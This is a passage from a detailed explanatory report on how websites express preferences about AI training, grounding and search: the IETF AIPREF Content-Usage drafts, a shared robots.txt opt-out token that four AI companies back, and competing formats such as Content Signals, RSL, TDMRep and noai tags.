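User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /staff/
```

The site also wants AI developers to train on one article, an open letter, so its server sends the letter with the header "Content-Usage: train-ai=y". Common Crawl's CCBot, which has no group of its own, gets these results:

| Page | Fetching | AI training | AI use | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /articles/storm.html | may fetch | disallowed | disallowed | allowed |
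| /articles/letter.html | may fetch | disallowed | disallowed | allowed |
| /press/launch.html | may fetch | allowed | unknown | unknown |
| /staff/rota.html | may not | none | none | none |

The header on the letter has no effect, because the "no" in robots.txt overrides it. For the press page, only the longest matching line in robots.txt counts. That line mentions only training, so the page loses the general line's refusal of AI use and its permission for search. To keep them, the owner would have to repeat every label on the /press/ line.

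GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, follows its own group. That group has no Content-Usage lines, so the refusals in the wildcard group don't apply to GPTBot. Every category is unknown for the storm article and the press page. For the letter, the only statement is the header, which allows training. Sites with a group for GPTBot are often the ones that care most about AI training, but they can't refuse it to GPTBot by adding a Content-Usage line to the wildcard group.

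### When the header and the file disagree

The rule that any "no" beats any "yes" comes from the vocabulary draft, where Keller and Thomson offer it as a default "absent some other means of resolving conflicts". In *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt*, Yudong Sheng (2026) asked the mailing list which preference a crawler should follow in the case of the open letter, where the header allows training and robots.txt disallows it. Thomson answered with the order "n > y > ?".

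John Mueller of Google worried that this lets robots.txt override any control on a single page. He wanted the more specific source to take precedence. A robots.txt line for /foo also covers /foo/bar and /foobarbuzz, whereas a header applies only to the page it comes with. Tyler Martin, who founded a company that licenses web content to AI developers, agreed. He compared the idea to CSS, the language for styling web pages, in which a specific rule overrides a general one.

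Thomson replied that all sources are equal by default, but that the definition of a carrier can give it precedence over others. He wasn't sure that such cases were common enough to justify building precedence into the vocabulary. The June 2025 minutes show that the ranking of robots.txt and headers had already been assigned to the attachment draft. Version 05 contains no such ranking, so the "no" still takes precedence.

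Mueller's argument is strong when one operator controls both sources. An owner who refuses training in general and sends a permission with one page has clearly made an exception. The owner can get the same result by writing the exception into robots.txt with a longer path:

```
Content-Usage: /articles/letter.html search=y, train-ai=y, ai-use=n
```

Adding lines to robots.txt is fine for one letter, but the lines for a hundred thousand pages with individual settings would exceed the file's 500-kibibyte limit.

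His argument is weaker when the statements come from different parties. If the most specific source always won, a permission that someone once stored inside an image file would override the refusal of the site that now publishes it. The current rule protects whoever objects, but it makes exceptions awkward. A reasonable compromise would be to let a header override robots.txt on the same site and keep the default for everything else. Thomson's answer is compatible with this.

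Private agreements can override a preference. Keller and Thomson expect that a publisher with a licensing deal can keep "train-ai=n" in its robots.txt while the licensee continues to train on its content. An individual draft from July 2026 proposes grants that a recipient could verify, so a crawler's operator could show it has permission.

### Mistakes that give no warning

A conflict inside a single statement follows a different rule from a conflict between two statements. If a label appears twice on one line, only the last value counts, whatever it is. Other small slips change the result too:

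| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| train-ai=n, train-ai=y | Training allowed |
| train-ai=no | Training unknown |
| train-ai="n" | Training unknown |
| Train-AI=n, search=y | Both unknown |
| train-ai=n; ai-use=n | Training disallowed, AI use unknown |
| train-ai=n ai-use=n | Both unknown |
| train-genai=n | Training unknown |

In the fourth row, one capital letter makes the whole statement unreadable, so both the permission for search and the refusal of training are lost. In the fifth, the semicolon turns "ai-use=n" into a parameter of the first label, which recipients must ignore. The last row contains a label from version 03 of the vocabulary. Recipients skip labels they do not know, so a site that copied its line from the September 2025 draft now states no preference about training.

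The result of conflicting preferences also depends on whether they appear in robots.txt or in HTTP headers. Two robots.txt lines for the same path, one with "train-ai=n" and one with "train-ai=y", count as a refusal. When a response has two Content-Usage headers, software joins them into one list before parsing them, and the later value applies. If the publisher's server sends "train-ai=n" and a delivery network adds "train-ai=y" below it, the result is a permission.

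A line with an error can also override a correct one. On a plain reading of the rules, the crawler chooses a line by its path before it reads the labels. If the line for /press/ has a misspelt label, the press pages have no preference on training, even if a correctly written general line disallows it.

Nearly all these mistakes result in a preference of "unknown", for which an AI company can choose its own default. The owner gets no error message, because Keller and Thomson do not treat most of them as errors. Tools that check a file before the owner publishes it would prevent most of the damage.

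### Closed pages have no preference

Under the draft, "paths that cannot be crawled have no associated usage preferences". If a publisher that wants nothing to do with AI writes "Disallow: /" for every crawler and adds "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", the second line therefore has no effect. If an AI company then finds one of the publisher's articles in a dataset or on another site, the article will carry no refusal. A publisher that let crawlers in and refused only training would have put its wishes on record.

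There is a case for not reading every Disallow as a refusal of AI training. A crawler that obeys Disallow has no copy of the page to apply a preference to. Owners also close paths for reasons unrelated to AI, such as reducing server load or keeping endless calendar pages out of search results, and may not object to training.

But this only shows that nobody should infer a preference from Disallow. It doesn't explain why an explicit "train-ai=n" should be ignored on a disallowed path. A better reason is that someone who finds a copy elsewhere often doesn't know the original address, so they can't look up the file that applies to it. That reason doesn't hold where the address is known, as it is for pages in Common Crawl's archive. The editors could let explicit preferences apply on disallowed paths and still keep the rules on fetching separate from preferences about use.

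A shared archive complicates this further. Suppose a site blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot. The preference in CCBot's own group or the wildcard group applies to the copy CCBot adds to the archive. If OpenAI later downloads the archive, nothing the owner wrote in GPTBot's group applies to that copy. On 6 November 2026, JF Farny opened a thread on the mailing list asking which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long.

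### Changes apply from the next fetch

Illyes and Thomson partly answer the question of when a preference applies. A crawler applies the robots.txt that was current when it fetched a page, and later changes do not affect that copy. Suppose a crawler fetches an article on 10 January, the publisher adds "train-ai=n" on 1 March, and the crawler fetches the article again on 20 April. Only the April copy carries the refusal. The preference for the January copy is still unknown, so the operator may train on that copy the following year without going against any stated wish.

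Caching of robots.txt can delay a change by another day. A header avoids this delay because it comes with the page, but a delivery network that stores pages may keep serving the old header until it refreshes them.

The rule gives operators certainty, because they can record one preference for each page when they fetch it and do not have to revisit every site before each training run. It also works in both directions, so a site that later allows training does not release the pages fetched earlier.

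Owners are at a disadvantage when a crawler rarely revisits their pages. A search engine returns often, so its records soon reflect a changed preference, but a crawler that gathers training data may visit an old article only once. An owner who first hears of Content-Usage in 2027 has no way to state a preference about copies a company already holds. Companies could check again before training, which the draft neither discourages nor recommends.

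### Copies that leave the preference behind

The header and robots.txt both attach a preference to the delivery of a file, so a photograph loses that preference when someone reposts it on another site. Illyes and Thomson describe two remedies but don't define either.

One way to attach a preference is to embed it in the file as metadata, so that it is copied along with the file. This is expected to work well, but images, audio, video and documents store metadata differently, so each format needs its own method, and plain text has no standard place for metadata. Under its charter, the IETF working group leaves these methods to the bodies that control the formats. It is to consult IPTC and the PLUS Coalition about theirs, and the web standards bodies WHATWG and W3C about HTML. Programs that later resize or convert images also often drop the metadata.

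The alternative is a registry, a database that links each statement to an identifier for the content and to the party that made it. A registry would work for plain text and would survive conversion, provided the identifier still matched. It could also show who stated a preference, whereas robots.txt shows only which server it came from. A site that republishes a photographer's work without permission can therefore set "train-ai=y" for it. A registry entry from the photographer would override that setting, because a "no" from any source takes precedence. The charter rules out setting up registries, however, so someone else would have to build and run them.

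Neither remedy helps unless AI companies look for it. Keller and Thomson point out that a recipient who doesn't recognise a method "will remain ignorant of that preference".

The group also disagrees about whether preferences should follow content everywhere. At the March 2026 meeting, one participant mentioned an earlier standard that required this. According to the IETF's minutes, Bailey had concerns about bundling preferences with content, and Victoria Noble warned of "chilling effects" if the text is unclear. One reason for the worry is a participant's prediction in June 2025 that some companies would treat a broad preference as a legal order and block uses that copyright exceptions allow. Putting the preference inside the file would extend that risk to everyone who received a copy.

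### Passing preferences on with a trained model

Training separates content from its preference most completely, because the resulting model contains neither the page nor the line in robots.txt. Issue 245 concerns a passage in version 08 of the vocabulary that would have developers pass preferences on when they distribute a model. A developer could either describe the full range of preferences attached to its training data or indicate which uses of the model are consistent with those preferences.

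The passage matters most for models that may be used only for certain purposes. Suppose a search company publishes a ranking model trained on pages whose owners allow search but refuse AI training. Someone who downloads it has no way to know that it may be used only for search, and might build a chatbot on it. The same problem arises with a spam filter trained on pages whose owners refuse AI training. A one-line notice that the model is only for search, or only for classification, would give the next developer the information they need.

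The benefit is smaller for an ordinary chatbot model. Its developer should already have left out pages whose owners refused training. A refusal of AI use concerns giving the page itself to a model, and anyone who downloads the model does not receive the page. The developer would therefore have little to pass on, while describing the "full range" of preferences across millions of sites could take a lot of work.

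The passage also sets out what compliance involves and calls it a requirement, although Keller and Thomson explain just before it that they do not address whether or how anyone should follow a preference. The charter excludes "auditing and other transparency measures for AI training", and an account of the preferences in a training set comes close to that. The passage applies only when a developer distributes a model, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access would have nothing to pass on, even if its customers used the model in ways that the owners had refused. Limiting the text to a notice of any conditions on the model's use would keep the useful part and meet most of these objections.

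### Past the milestone

The group was due to send both drafts to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards, in August 2026, but it missed the date. The IETF had set that deadline on 23 September 2025, days after the failed last call ended. As late as June 2025, the group had seemed close to finishing, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

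The vocabulary caused much more of the delay than the carriers did. Thomson's forerunner of February 2025 already had both a robots.txt rule and a header. Illyes and Thomson's version 04 (2025) has nearly the same robots.txt rules as version 05. In between, the attachment draft lapsed because Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and the IETF still listed it as expired in July 2026. The chairs had described their goal as a "Minimum Viable Product" in March, and in April the group planned to take up the attachment draft again in June.

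Version 05 shows signs of this neglect. It relies on version 07 of the vocabulary, which had no category for AI use, and its worked example still contains "ai=y", a label from Thomson's forerunner. It also cites the combining rule by an outdated section number. These errors are easy to fix, but the group still needs to decide the precedence of headers, the treatment of closed pages and what to do about issue 245.

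On 5 November 2026 Nottingham posted a list of issues that still needed proposals or discussion before the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The next day he polled the group about holding another meeting in February 2027, when version 05 expires.

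## The shared training opt-out backed by four AI companies

Two months after AIPREF missed its August milestone, Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, proposed a smaller mechanism that companies could adopt without waiting for the group. Kelley submitted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* to the IETF as an individual draft on 30 October 2026. It covers only AI training. A site states its preference in an ordinary robots.txt group, but the User-Agent line carries a policy token, which names a use of content instead of a crawler.

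Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour the token, and Kelley told the AIPREF mailing list that Anthropic had started building support for it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, only Microsoft gave a start date.

### A group addressed to a use

Kelley gives this example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
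Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Disallow expresses a preference against AI training on the matching pages, and Allow expresses a preference for it. Kelley takes the definition of AI training from AIPREF's vocabulary, so classifying a page or using it to answer a question does not count as training.

To find the preference for a page, a company looks for a group that contains the token. If the file has no such group, the site has expressed no preference. Otherwise the longest rule that matches the page's path decides, as it does for fetching. The page /press-kit/logo.html matches both rules in the example, and the Allow rule applies because it is longer, at eleven characters to one. The page /press-kit.html matches only "Disallow: /", so the site has refused training on it.

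Kelley set five goals for the design. Rijo reports that they include letting owners attach a preference to a single path, keeping the rules as close as possible to RFC 9309, and letting owners express a preference without restating existing rules, because robots.txt files have a limited size.

Under RFC 9309, which the opt-out follows closely, a crawler may fetch any path that no rule matches. If a company applies this default to the token, a group containing only "Disallow: /archive/" would leave the rest of the site open to training. An owner can avoid this uncertainty by always including a rule for "/". Each host has its own robots.txt file, so a publisher whose blog is on a separate host needs the group there too.

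The two underscores at the start of the name make accidental matches unlikely. Some crawlers do not compare names exactly, as Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*. For example, a crawler called MistralAI-Training might obey a group addressed to just "training" because its own name contains that word. RFC 9309 permits underscores in names.

### Why older files express no preference

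A crawler with no group of its own normally follows the wildcard group. Kelley makes an exception for the token, which a wildcard group never matches.

Site owners wrote most wildcard groups to manage fetching, long before the token existed. If these groups applied to the token, then as soon as a company supported it, the owner of a site with "Allow: /" would seem to welcome AI training and the owner of a test server with "Disallow: /" would seem to object to it, though neither had expressed a view on the subject.

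The exception means that every robots.txt file written before the draft expresses no preference through the token, as Kelley told the mailing list. This includes files that block every crawler and files that refuse GPTBot or Google-Extended by name, since each of those named rules applies only to the company that defined it. Kessler, who writes for buyers of web data, concludes that a vendor's promise to respect robots.txt covers crawling but not training.

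### The group does not stop a fetch

A crawler that honours the token will still request the page, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. No crawler is named __usage_ai-training, so "Disallow: /" in that group does not block any crawler. A site that wants to reduce its server load still has to name the crawlers in robots.txt or block them at the network.

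The syntax makes this easy to get wrong, because the same Disallow line can have two meanings in one group:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

This file disallows two crawlers on every page and opts the site out of training by every participating company. An owner who already blocks training crawlers can refuse training with one extra line. An owner who adds the token and then deletes the older names, thinking it replaces them, will let the crawlers back in.

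It makes sense to keep both the crawler rules and the token. The rules limit fetching, and the token could cover copies that a company gets elsewhere. A company looks up the preference only in the token's own group, so a refusal appears to cover even pages that crawlers are not allowed to fetch. But under the attachment draft by Illyes and Thomson, such pages have no preference.

### The same wish written two ways

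Suppose a site closes its staff pages to crawlers, has a separate group for GPTBot, and wants to refuse AI training everywhere except in its press section. With the Content-Usage line from the attachment draft, the owner would write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /staff/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
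```

With the token, the same site would write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /staff/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A Content-Usage line applies to one group of crawlers in robots.txt, so the site owner repeats it in every group. The shared opt-out token has its own group, which all four companies read.

| | Token | Content-Usage |
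|---|---|---|
| Added lines for this site | 3 | 4 |
| Added lines with a wildcard group and ten named groups | 3 | 22 |
| Uses it can express | AI training | AI training, AI use, search |
| Different preferences for different crawlers | No | Yes |
| Can accompany a single response as a header | No | Yes |
| Two opposite rules for the same path | Training allowed | Training refused |
| Adding another use | New token, often a new group | New label on the same line |
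| Status at the IETF | Individual draft | Working group draft |

The main practical difference is whether existing parsers can read the preference. Google's robots.txt parser discards any line it does not recognise, Sasson notes, so a Content-Usage line never reaches the rest of Google's systems. A parser that can find the group for Googlebot can already find the group for the token. Cooper considers this the key advantage of Kelley's approach, because many deployed crawlers could read the preference sooner.

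Companies will still have to change how they read robots.txt. If a file does not name the token, a standard parser falls back to the wildcard group, which Kelley rules out for the token. A standard parser also returns only yes or no, while the token has three possible results: in favour, against and no preference. A company that looked up the token with an unmodified parser would treat every blanket Disallow as a refusal of training and every file without rules as consent.

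Content-Usage is easier to extend. If AIPREF defined a fourth category, an owner could add a label to an existing line, and companies that did not know the label would skip it. Kelley's design could also add tokens, such as one for search, since the abstract refers to "a per-purpose policy token". A site could list several tokens above one set of rules if the same rules applied to each use. A publisher with different exceptions for training, grounding and search would need three groups, and companies would have to agree on how the tokens interact. AIPREF's vocabulary already has a rule for how its categories interact, which is that search overrides the others.

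Neither format has any effect yet. Lumar, which makes website-auditing software, listed the Content-Usage line as "specification only" in its *AIPREF Content-Usage* on 5 October 2026. It will not include the line in a site's score until the attachment draft becomes an RFC.

### What each company promised

Google's target for supporting the token is 2027 in John Mueller's post and early 2027 in its crawler documentation. If a site opts out through the token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. Google's existing controls will continue to work, and a site can use them to treat Google differently from other companies. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an easier way to express a preference on training.

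Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 "as it crawls", so a new refusal will probably not take effect for a page until Bing's crawler next visits it. Microsoft is also adding a way to set the training preference for a single page, with a meta tag (a line of code in the page) or an HTTP header. This setting overrides robots.txt for that page.

OpenAI intends to support the token "in the coming months" and to publish the details when it does, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Its existing crawler controls will stay in force. The company describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training", but the IETF definition does not use the word "foundational" and also covers fine-tuning. The difference may be loose phrasing, but OpenAI's promised update should make clear whether fine-tuning is included.

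Anthropic's commitment comes from Kelley's message to the mailing list. He gave no date and said that support across the company's services would take time.

Meta has not committed to the shared opt-out, though its spokesperson Andy Stone said on X that the company is firmly in favour of letting publishers state such preferences (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). For now, sites that want to keep their pages out of Meta's training have to name Meta's crawler.

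### Microsoft separates grounding from training

Unlike the other three companies, Microsoft also added a preference for grounding, which the token does not cover. Site owners set it page by page, and grounding is allowed by default. They can refuse it altogether or choose a middle value, DisallowExtended, which lets Microsoft use the page in its own products, such as Copilot and Bing's AI Mode, but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Refusing grounding can make a site less visible in AI answers but does not affect its listing in Bing's ordinary results.

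The new preferences replace two similar tags, NoArchive and NoCache. NoArchive originally asked search engines not to offer a stored copy of a page. In 2023, Microsoft gave both tags a second meaning, described in Microsoft Bing's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*. Pages with NoCache could still appear in Bing's chatbot answers, in a limited form. According to Rijo's *Explaining noarchive* (2026), NoArchive kept a page out of both Copilot and AI training. An owner therefore could not use NoArchive to refuse training while letting Copilot cite the page, which the new preferences allow.

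Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, and Sasson give the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites still using NoArchive or NoCache can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft starts to honour the new training and grounding preferences |
| 1 March 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting as AI controls |
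| 30 September 2027 | The temporary preferences expire |

If a page's owner has set no new preference by 1 March, the page will be open to grounding until Microsoft recrawls it and finds one. Even before that date, once Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it disregards all the site's NoArchive and NoCache tags. Sasson warns that an owner who converts a few pages first will remove the old protection from all the others.

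The shared token seems to count as one of these new preferences, since Microsoft has adopted it as its training signal. If so, a publisher that uses NoArchive to keep its articles out of Copilot could open them to grounding at Microsoft by adding the token to refuse training at all four companies. To be safe, the publisher should set a grounding preference on every page with an old tag before Microsoft starts reading the token in February.

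### One file at four companies

Take a publisher that wants to refuse AI training and has no objection to search or grounding. It writes:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Once all four companies have switched on support, the file will have these effects on an article outside /staff/:

| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
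| Crawlers may fetch it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI training | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Grounding | Refused in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordinary search results | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The publisher gets what it asked for at three companies. At Google it also loses grounding, because the token will act as a refusal of Google-Extended, which controls both training and grounding. Mueller points out that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended can appear in the answers of the Gemini apps and receive clicks from them. To return to those answers, the publisher could add:

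```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

Kessler notes that Google treats this rule as more specific than the token. But the rule also allows training, and no combination of lines lets a publisher allow grounding without training. Google chose to tie the two uses together. Kelley's token covers only training, and Microsoft has shown that a company can handle the two uses separately.

An existing Google-Extended group may also undermine the shared opt-out. Google has said it will apply the shared token where Google-Extended is not explicitly specified. If the publisher wrote "Disallow: /premium/" for Google-Extended in 2024 and left the rest of its site open, then on a plain reading that group still governs the whole site, and Google may train on everything outside /premium/ despite the new refusal. The publisher could avoid this by deleting the group or extending its Disallow rule to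 the whole site.

The shared opt-out may also cover less of Google than the table suggests. Eli Collins testified in 2025 that Google applied its own opt-out only to DeepMind. If that is still true, the shared token will have the same limit, although the definition Kelley borrows does not depend on which team trains the model. AI Overviews have a separate control, which the token does not change.

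It is unclear what OpenAI does when a publisher's file opts out of training through the token but also says "Allow: /" for GPTBot. OpenAI could reasonably fetch the pages and leave them out of training, or it could treat the permission as an exception, as Google does with its own token. Sasson found no answer in OpenAI's post or its crawler documentation and recommends keeping the token and the GPTBot rule consistent. The reverse conflict matters less. If the file disallows GPTBot but allows training through the token, OpenAI's training crawler stays away, and the permission could affect only copies that OpenAI obtains another way.

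### No token for search or grounding

Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, regrets that the companies' token covers only training. Google and Microsoft together hold almost the entire web search market, and AIPREF had provisionally agreed most of its definition of search. A second token, for search, would have let a site write "search yes, training no" in a form both companies had promised to read. Cooper also notes that the industry is now focused on what happens when a model answers a question, which the token does not cover.

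Mueller's post includes a partial reply from Google, which says that the token gives sites early access to the IETF's definition of AI training while discussions continue on the rest of the vocabulary. This is a fair point for grounding, because the working group still disagrees about AI use, and a token with a contested meaning would not be useful. The argument is much weaker for search, where the definition was nearly as settled as the one the companies adopted. Even for grounding, Microsoft offered its own preference without an agreed definition.

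A search token would have helped publishers less than a grounding token, because publishers can already tell Googlebot and bingbot not to crawl their sites. It would have been useful for allowing search, because under the vocabulary that permission includes the training that search needs and no other training.

### Training without an opt-out

Publishers also object to where AI companies get their material and to what they do when a site states no preference. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, says the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Kelley's text is more neutral, because a site without the group has expressed no preference. But if a company trains on such pages by default, the result is the same as if the site had agreed, and none of the four companies has promised not to do so.

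Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". He told Digiday, whose reporting Abu-Fadel summarises, that the companies have not promised to avoid buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. A company could honour the token in its own crawling and still train on a copy of the same page that someone else collected.

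Common Crawl's archive records the address of each page, so a company could look up the token on the original site before training on the copy. Sites would have to rely on the company's promise to do this, and none of the announcements includes one. The token cannot protect text from scrapers who do not record where they found it.

Bannister still sees some use in the token, calling it "one other arrow to put in your quiver". That seems about right for a large publisher with staff who track crawler names. A small site owner who has never listed those names gains more, because a two-line group opts the site out of training by four of the largest AI companies.

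### A standard by adoption

The IETF's page for the draft carries a notice that it has "no formal standing" in the standards process. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and Cooper estimates that more than 1,000 are submitted each year. AIPREF had not considered Kelley's draft when Cooper wrote on 4 November. The group could adopt it, merge its idea into the attachment draft or do neither.

She argues that this may not matter. If enough site owners add the token because the largest companies read it, it will become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the working group decides. Springer called the companies' collective backing of a draft before any review "the antithesis" of how standards work.

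The history of robots.txt gives the companies some defence for adopting the opt-out before it is a standard, since search engines followed robots.txt long before the IETF standardised it. Early use also exposes problems that a working group might miss, such as the conflicts with Google-Extended and NoArchive. But the webmasters who ran the sites agreed on the robots.txt rules in 1994, before search engines followed them. This time the companies that want the content chose the mechanism and the single use it covers, and publishers had no chance to comment on the draft before the 2026 announcements.

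Google says it will keep working with publishers and others to refine the proposal through the IETF. OpenAI says its support strengthens its "continued participation" in the group, though Cooper describes its contributions so far as minimal.

Adoption also puts into use a definition that the group has not finished. Kelley takes the AI training category from a vocabulary whose editors changed its scope in both versions after April 2026. If they change it again, a refusal written this autumn could cover more or less than its author intended, even if the file stays the same. The companies could also keep the older wording, which would leave two meanings of AI training in use.

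At the end of November, specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a reference page for web developers, still listed no company that had switched on support. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he updates it. Nottingham polled AIPREF's members about a February meeting. If it goes ahead, Microsoft will have started to act on the token by then.

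## Other formats: Content Signals, licence files and page tags

The shared token lets a site refuse AI training and nothing more. Suppose a publisher wants to allow search, refuse AI training, and allow grounding only if the answer links to the article. The closest it can get with AIPREF's Content-Usage line is:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n, ai-use=y
```

This loses the condition about the link. Adding a parameter, as in "ai-use=y;link", would not help, because Keller and Thomson require recipients to ignore it. Writing "ai-use=n" would refuse the answers the publisher wants. Organisations outside the IETF have published their own formats, and some of these formats can express more of what the publisher wants.

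### Content Signals

Cloudflare (2025), whose network delivers pages for millions of websites, released Content Signals in September 2025. A site adds one line to a group in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The search signal covers building a search index and showing links and short excerpts, but not generated summaries. The ai-input signal covers putting content into an AI model, for example to ground its answers, and ai-train covers training or fine-tuning AI models. If a site leaves a signal out, it neither grants nor restricts that use.

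All of this is in robots.txt, with the definitions written as comments, which people can read and programs skip. According to the comments, the signals are a condition of accessing the site and an express reservation of rights under EU copyright law. Cloudflare's announcement more modestly describes them as preferences that some companies might ignore.

Most of the format's reach comes from Cloudflare writing robots.txt files for its customers. At launch, customers had turned on this managed file for over 3.8 million domains, and Cloudflare set them all to "search=yes, ai-train=no". It left out ai-input because it did not want to guess what those customers wanted. Large publishers have been slower to adopt the format. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* covers 502 of them, and 21 use the line.

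Cloudflare is now testing a fourth field, "use", according to Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting*, a documentation page updated in October 2026. The field limits what a crawler may keep and reuse:

- use=immediate allows it to interact with the page but store nothing
- use=reference allows it to index, excerpt and link back
- use=full allows it to summarise and reproduce

Cloudflare adds "use=reference" to the managed files. This value comes nearest to the publisher's wish because it is the only one whose definition includes a link. But only the definition of "full" includes summaries, which suggests that "reference" rules out a generated answer even if it has a link. If so, Cloudflare has now made the guess about grounding that it declined to make in 2025. If a publisher writes "ai-input=yes, use=reference", AI companies must work out whether a model may read the page but not summarise it.

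The managed file can also change who may fetch a site's pages. Cloudflare adds its own block, including a wildcard group with "Allow: /", before the site's existing robots.txt. If the existing wildcard group blocks everything with "Disallow: /", a crawler that merges the two groups will follow the Allow rule because the two rules are equally specific. The site would then be open to every crawler the file does not name. Cloudflare may handle this case differently, but its documentation includes no exception. An owner who turns the feature on should check the combined file.

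### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) puts only a pointer in robots.txt:

```
License: https://example.com/license.xml
```

The terms are in the file at that address. Its format comes from the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), whose editors include people from Condé Nast, Yahoo, O'Reilly and Automattic. The publisher in the example would write:

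```xml
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">search ai-index ai-input</permits>
      <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
      <payment type="attribution"/>
    </license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

The "attribution" payment means visible credit and a working link to the source. Ordinary search results already have the link, so a search engine can easily meet the condition. The label ai-index covers storing a page in an AI system's internal index, which must happen before a chatbot can look the page up. The licence allows only the uses it lists under "permits", so it would not allow training even without the "prohibits" line.

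RSL is the only format here that can set separate terms for search, AI training and bulk download. It can also limit a licence to certain countries or to users such as schools and non-commercial projects, require reports on use, and set a price. A publisher can charge once, by subscription, per crawl, per training run, or each time a page contributes to an AI answer. One example in the specification charges $0.015 per crawl, or $15,000 for a million pages.

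The extra detail can cause new errors. A publisher might put search and grounding in separate licences so that only grounding requires a link. But each list of permitted uses excludes any use it omits, and the RSL Technical Steering Committee tells clients to interpret licences conservatively, so a client could conclude that each licence prohibits what the other allows. The licences are presumably alternatives, since the specification lets a site publish several for the same content, but its rules on conflicts do not confirm this.

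RSL handles crawler groups better than the AIPREF draft does. An owner can place a License line outside all the groups, and it applies to every crawler whose group has no such line. A site with a separate group for GPTBot therefore needs only one License line.

RSL also applies later licence changes to copies that a company already holds, which the attachment draft by Illyes and Thomson does not. The company has to check the licence for changes every 30 days, unless the file sets another period. This suits grounding, where a company keeps a page and uses it repeatedly, but it does little for training, because a company cannot apply new terms to a finished model.

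Under RSL, a client that finds no valid licence must treat the page as unlicensed. Companies that haven't adopted RSL can interpret a missing licence as they like. RSL's *The content rights standard for the Internet* lists Reddit, Creative Commons and Cloudflare among its featured supporters, but none of the four companies that backed the shared token. Among the publishers in IPTC's *RSL — License*, only Bild and The Guardian use the pointer.

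### The TDM Reservation Protocol

EU copyright law allows anyone to mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has reserved that right. *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024), a report from a W3C community group, defines a way to make that reservation. Community groups are open forums, and their reports are not W3C standards.

The site places a file called tdmrep.json in its /.well-known/ directory:

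```json
[
  {
    "location": "/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://example.com/policies/1.json"
  }
]
```

A value of 1 reserves the right to mine, and 0 allows mining. The optional policy address links to a policy on how to get permission. The policy can give contact details, require companies to obtain consent or pay, and limit mining to research or non-research purposes. It cannot require a link, so the publisher in the example can only refuse mining and invite companies to ask about grounding.

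A site can also put the two values in an HTTP header, a web page, an e-book or a PDF. A crawler reads the site's file first, then checks each header and document, and a later value replaces an earlier one. An owner can so refuse mining in general but allow it for a single article, the kind of exception John Mueller of Google wanted from AIPREF. Crawlers apply the first matching rule in tdmrep.json, rather than the longest as in robots.txt, so a rule for "/" at the top of the file overrides every rule below it.

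The TDM Reservation Protocol has no setting for search. Its W3C community group required that reserving text and data mining rights not affect indexing or ranking, but the file doesn't mention this, so search companies have to know it already.

*robots for non techies*, by the W3C TDM Reservation Protocol Community Group, gives two reasons for not extending robots.txt. An owner would have to name every mining crawler, and adding a general purpose to the syntax could break existing crawlers, which made it "a dangerous move". The first reason was sound, but the second now looks too cautious. Google's webmaster tools sometimes report "Syntax not understood" for Content-Signal lines, but Cloudflare has seen no effect on crawling.

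### Page tags

DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, introduced the tags noai and noimageai in 2022 and offered them to all websites. An owner adds one to a page's code:

```html
<meta name="robots" content="noai">
```

An image file has no HTML to hold a tag, so the server can send the same word in an X-Robots-Tag header. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* explains that the tags are an instruction not to use the content in AI datasets. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* traces a third tag, noml, to the same policy, although DeviantArt's instructions name only noai and noimageai.

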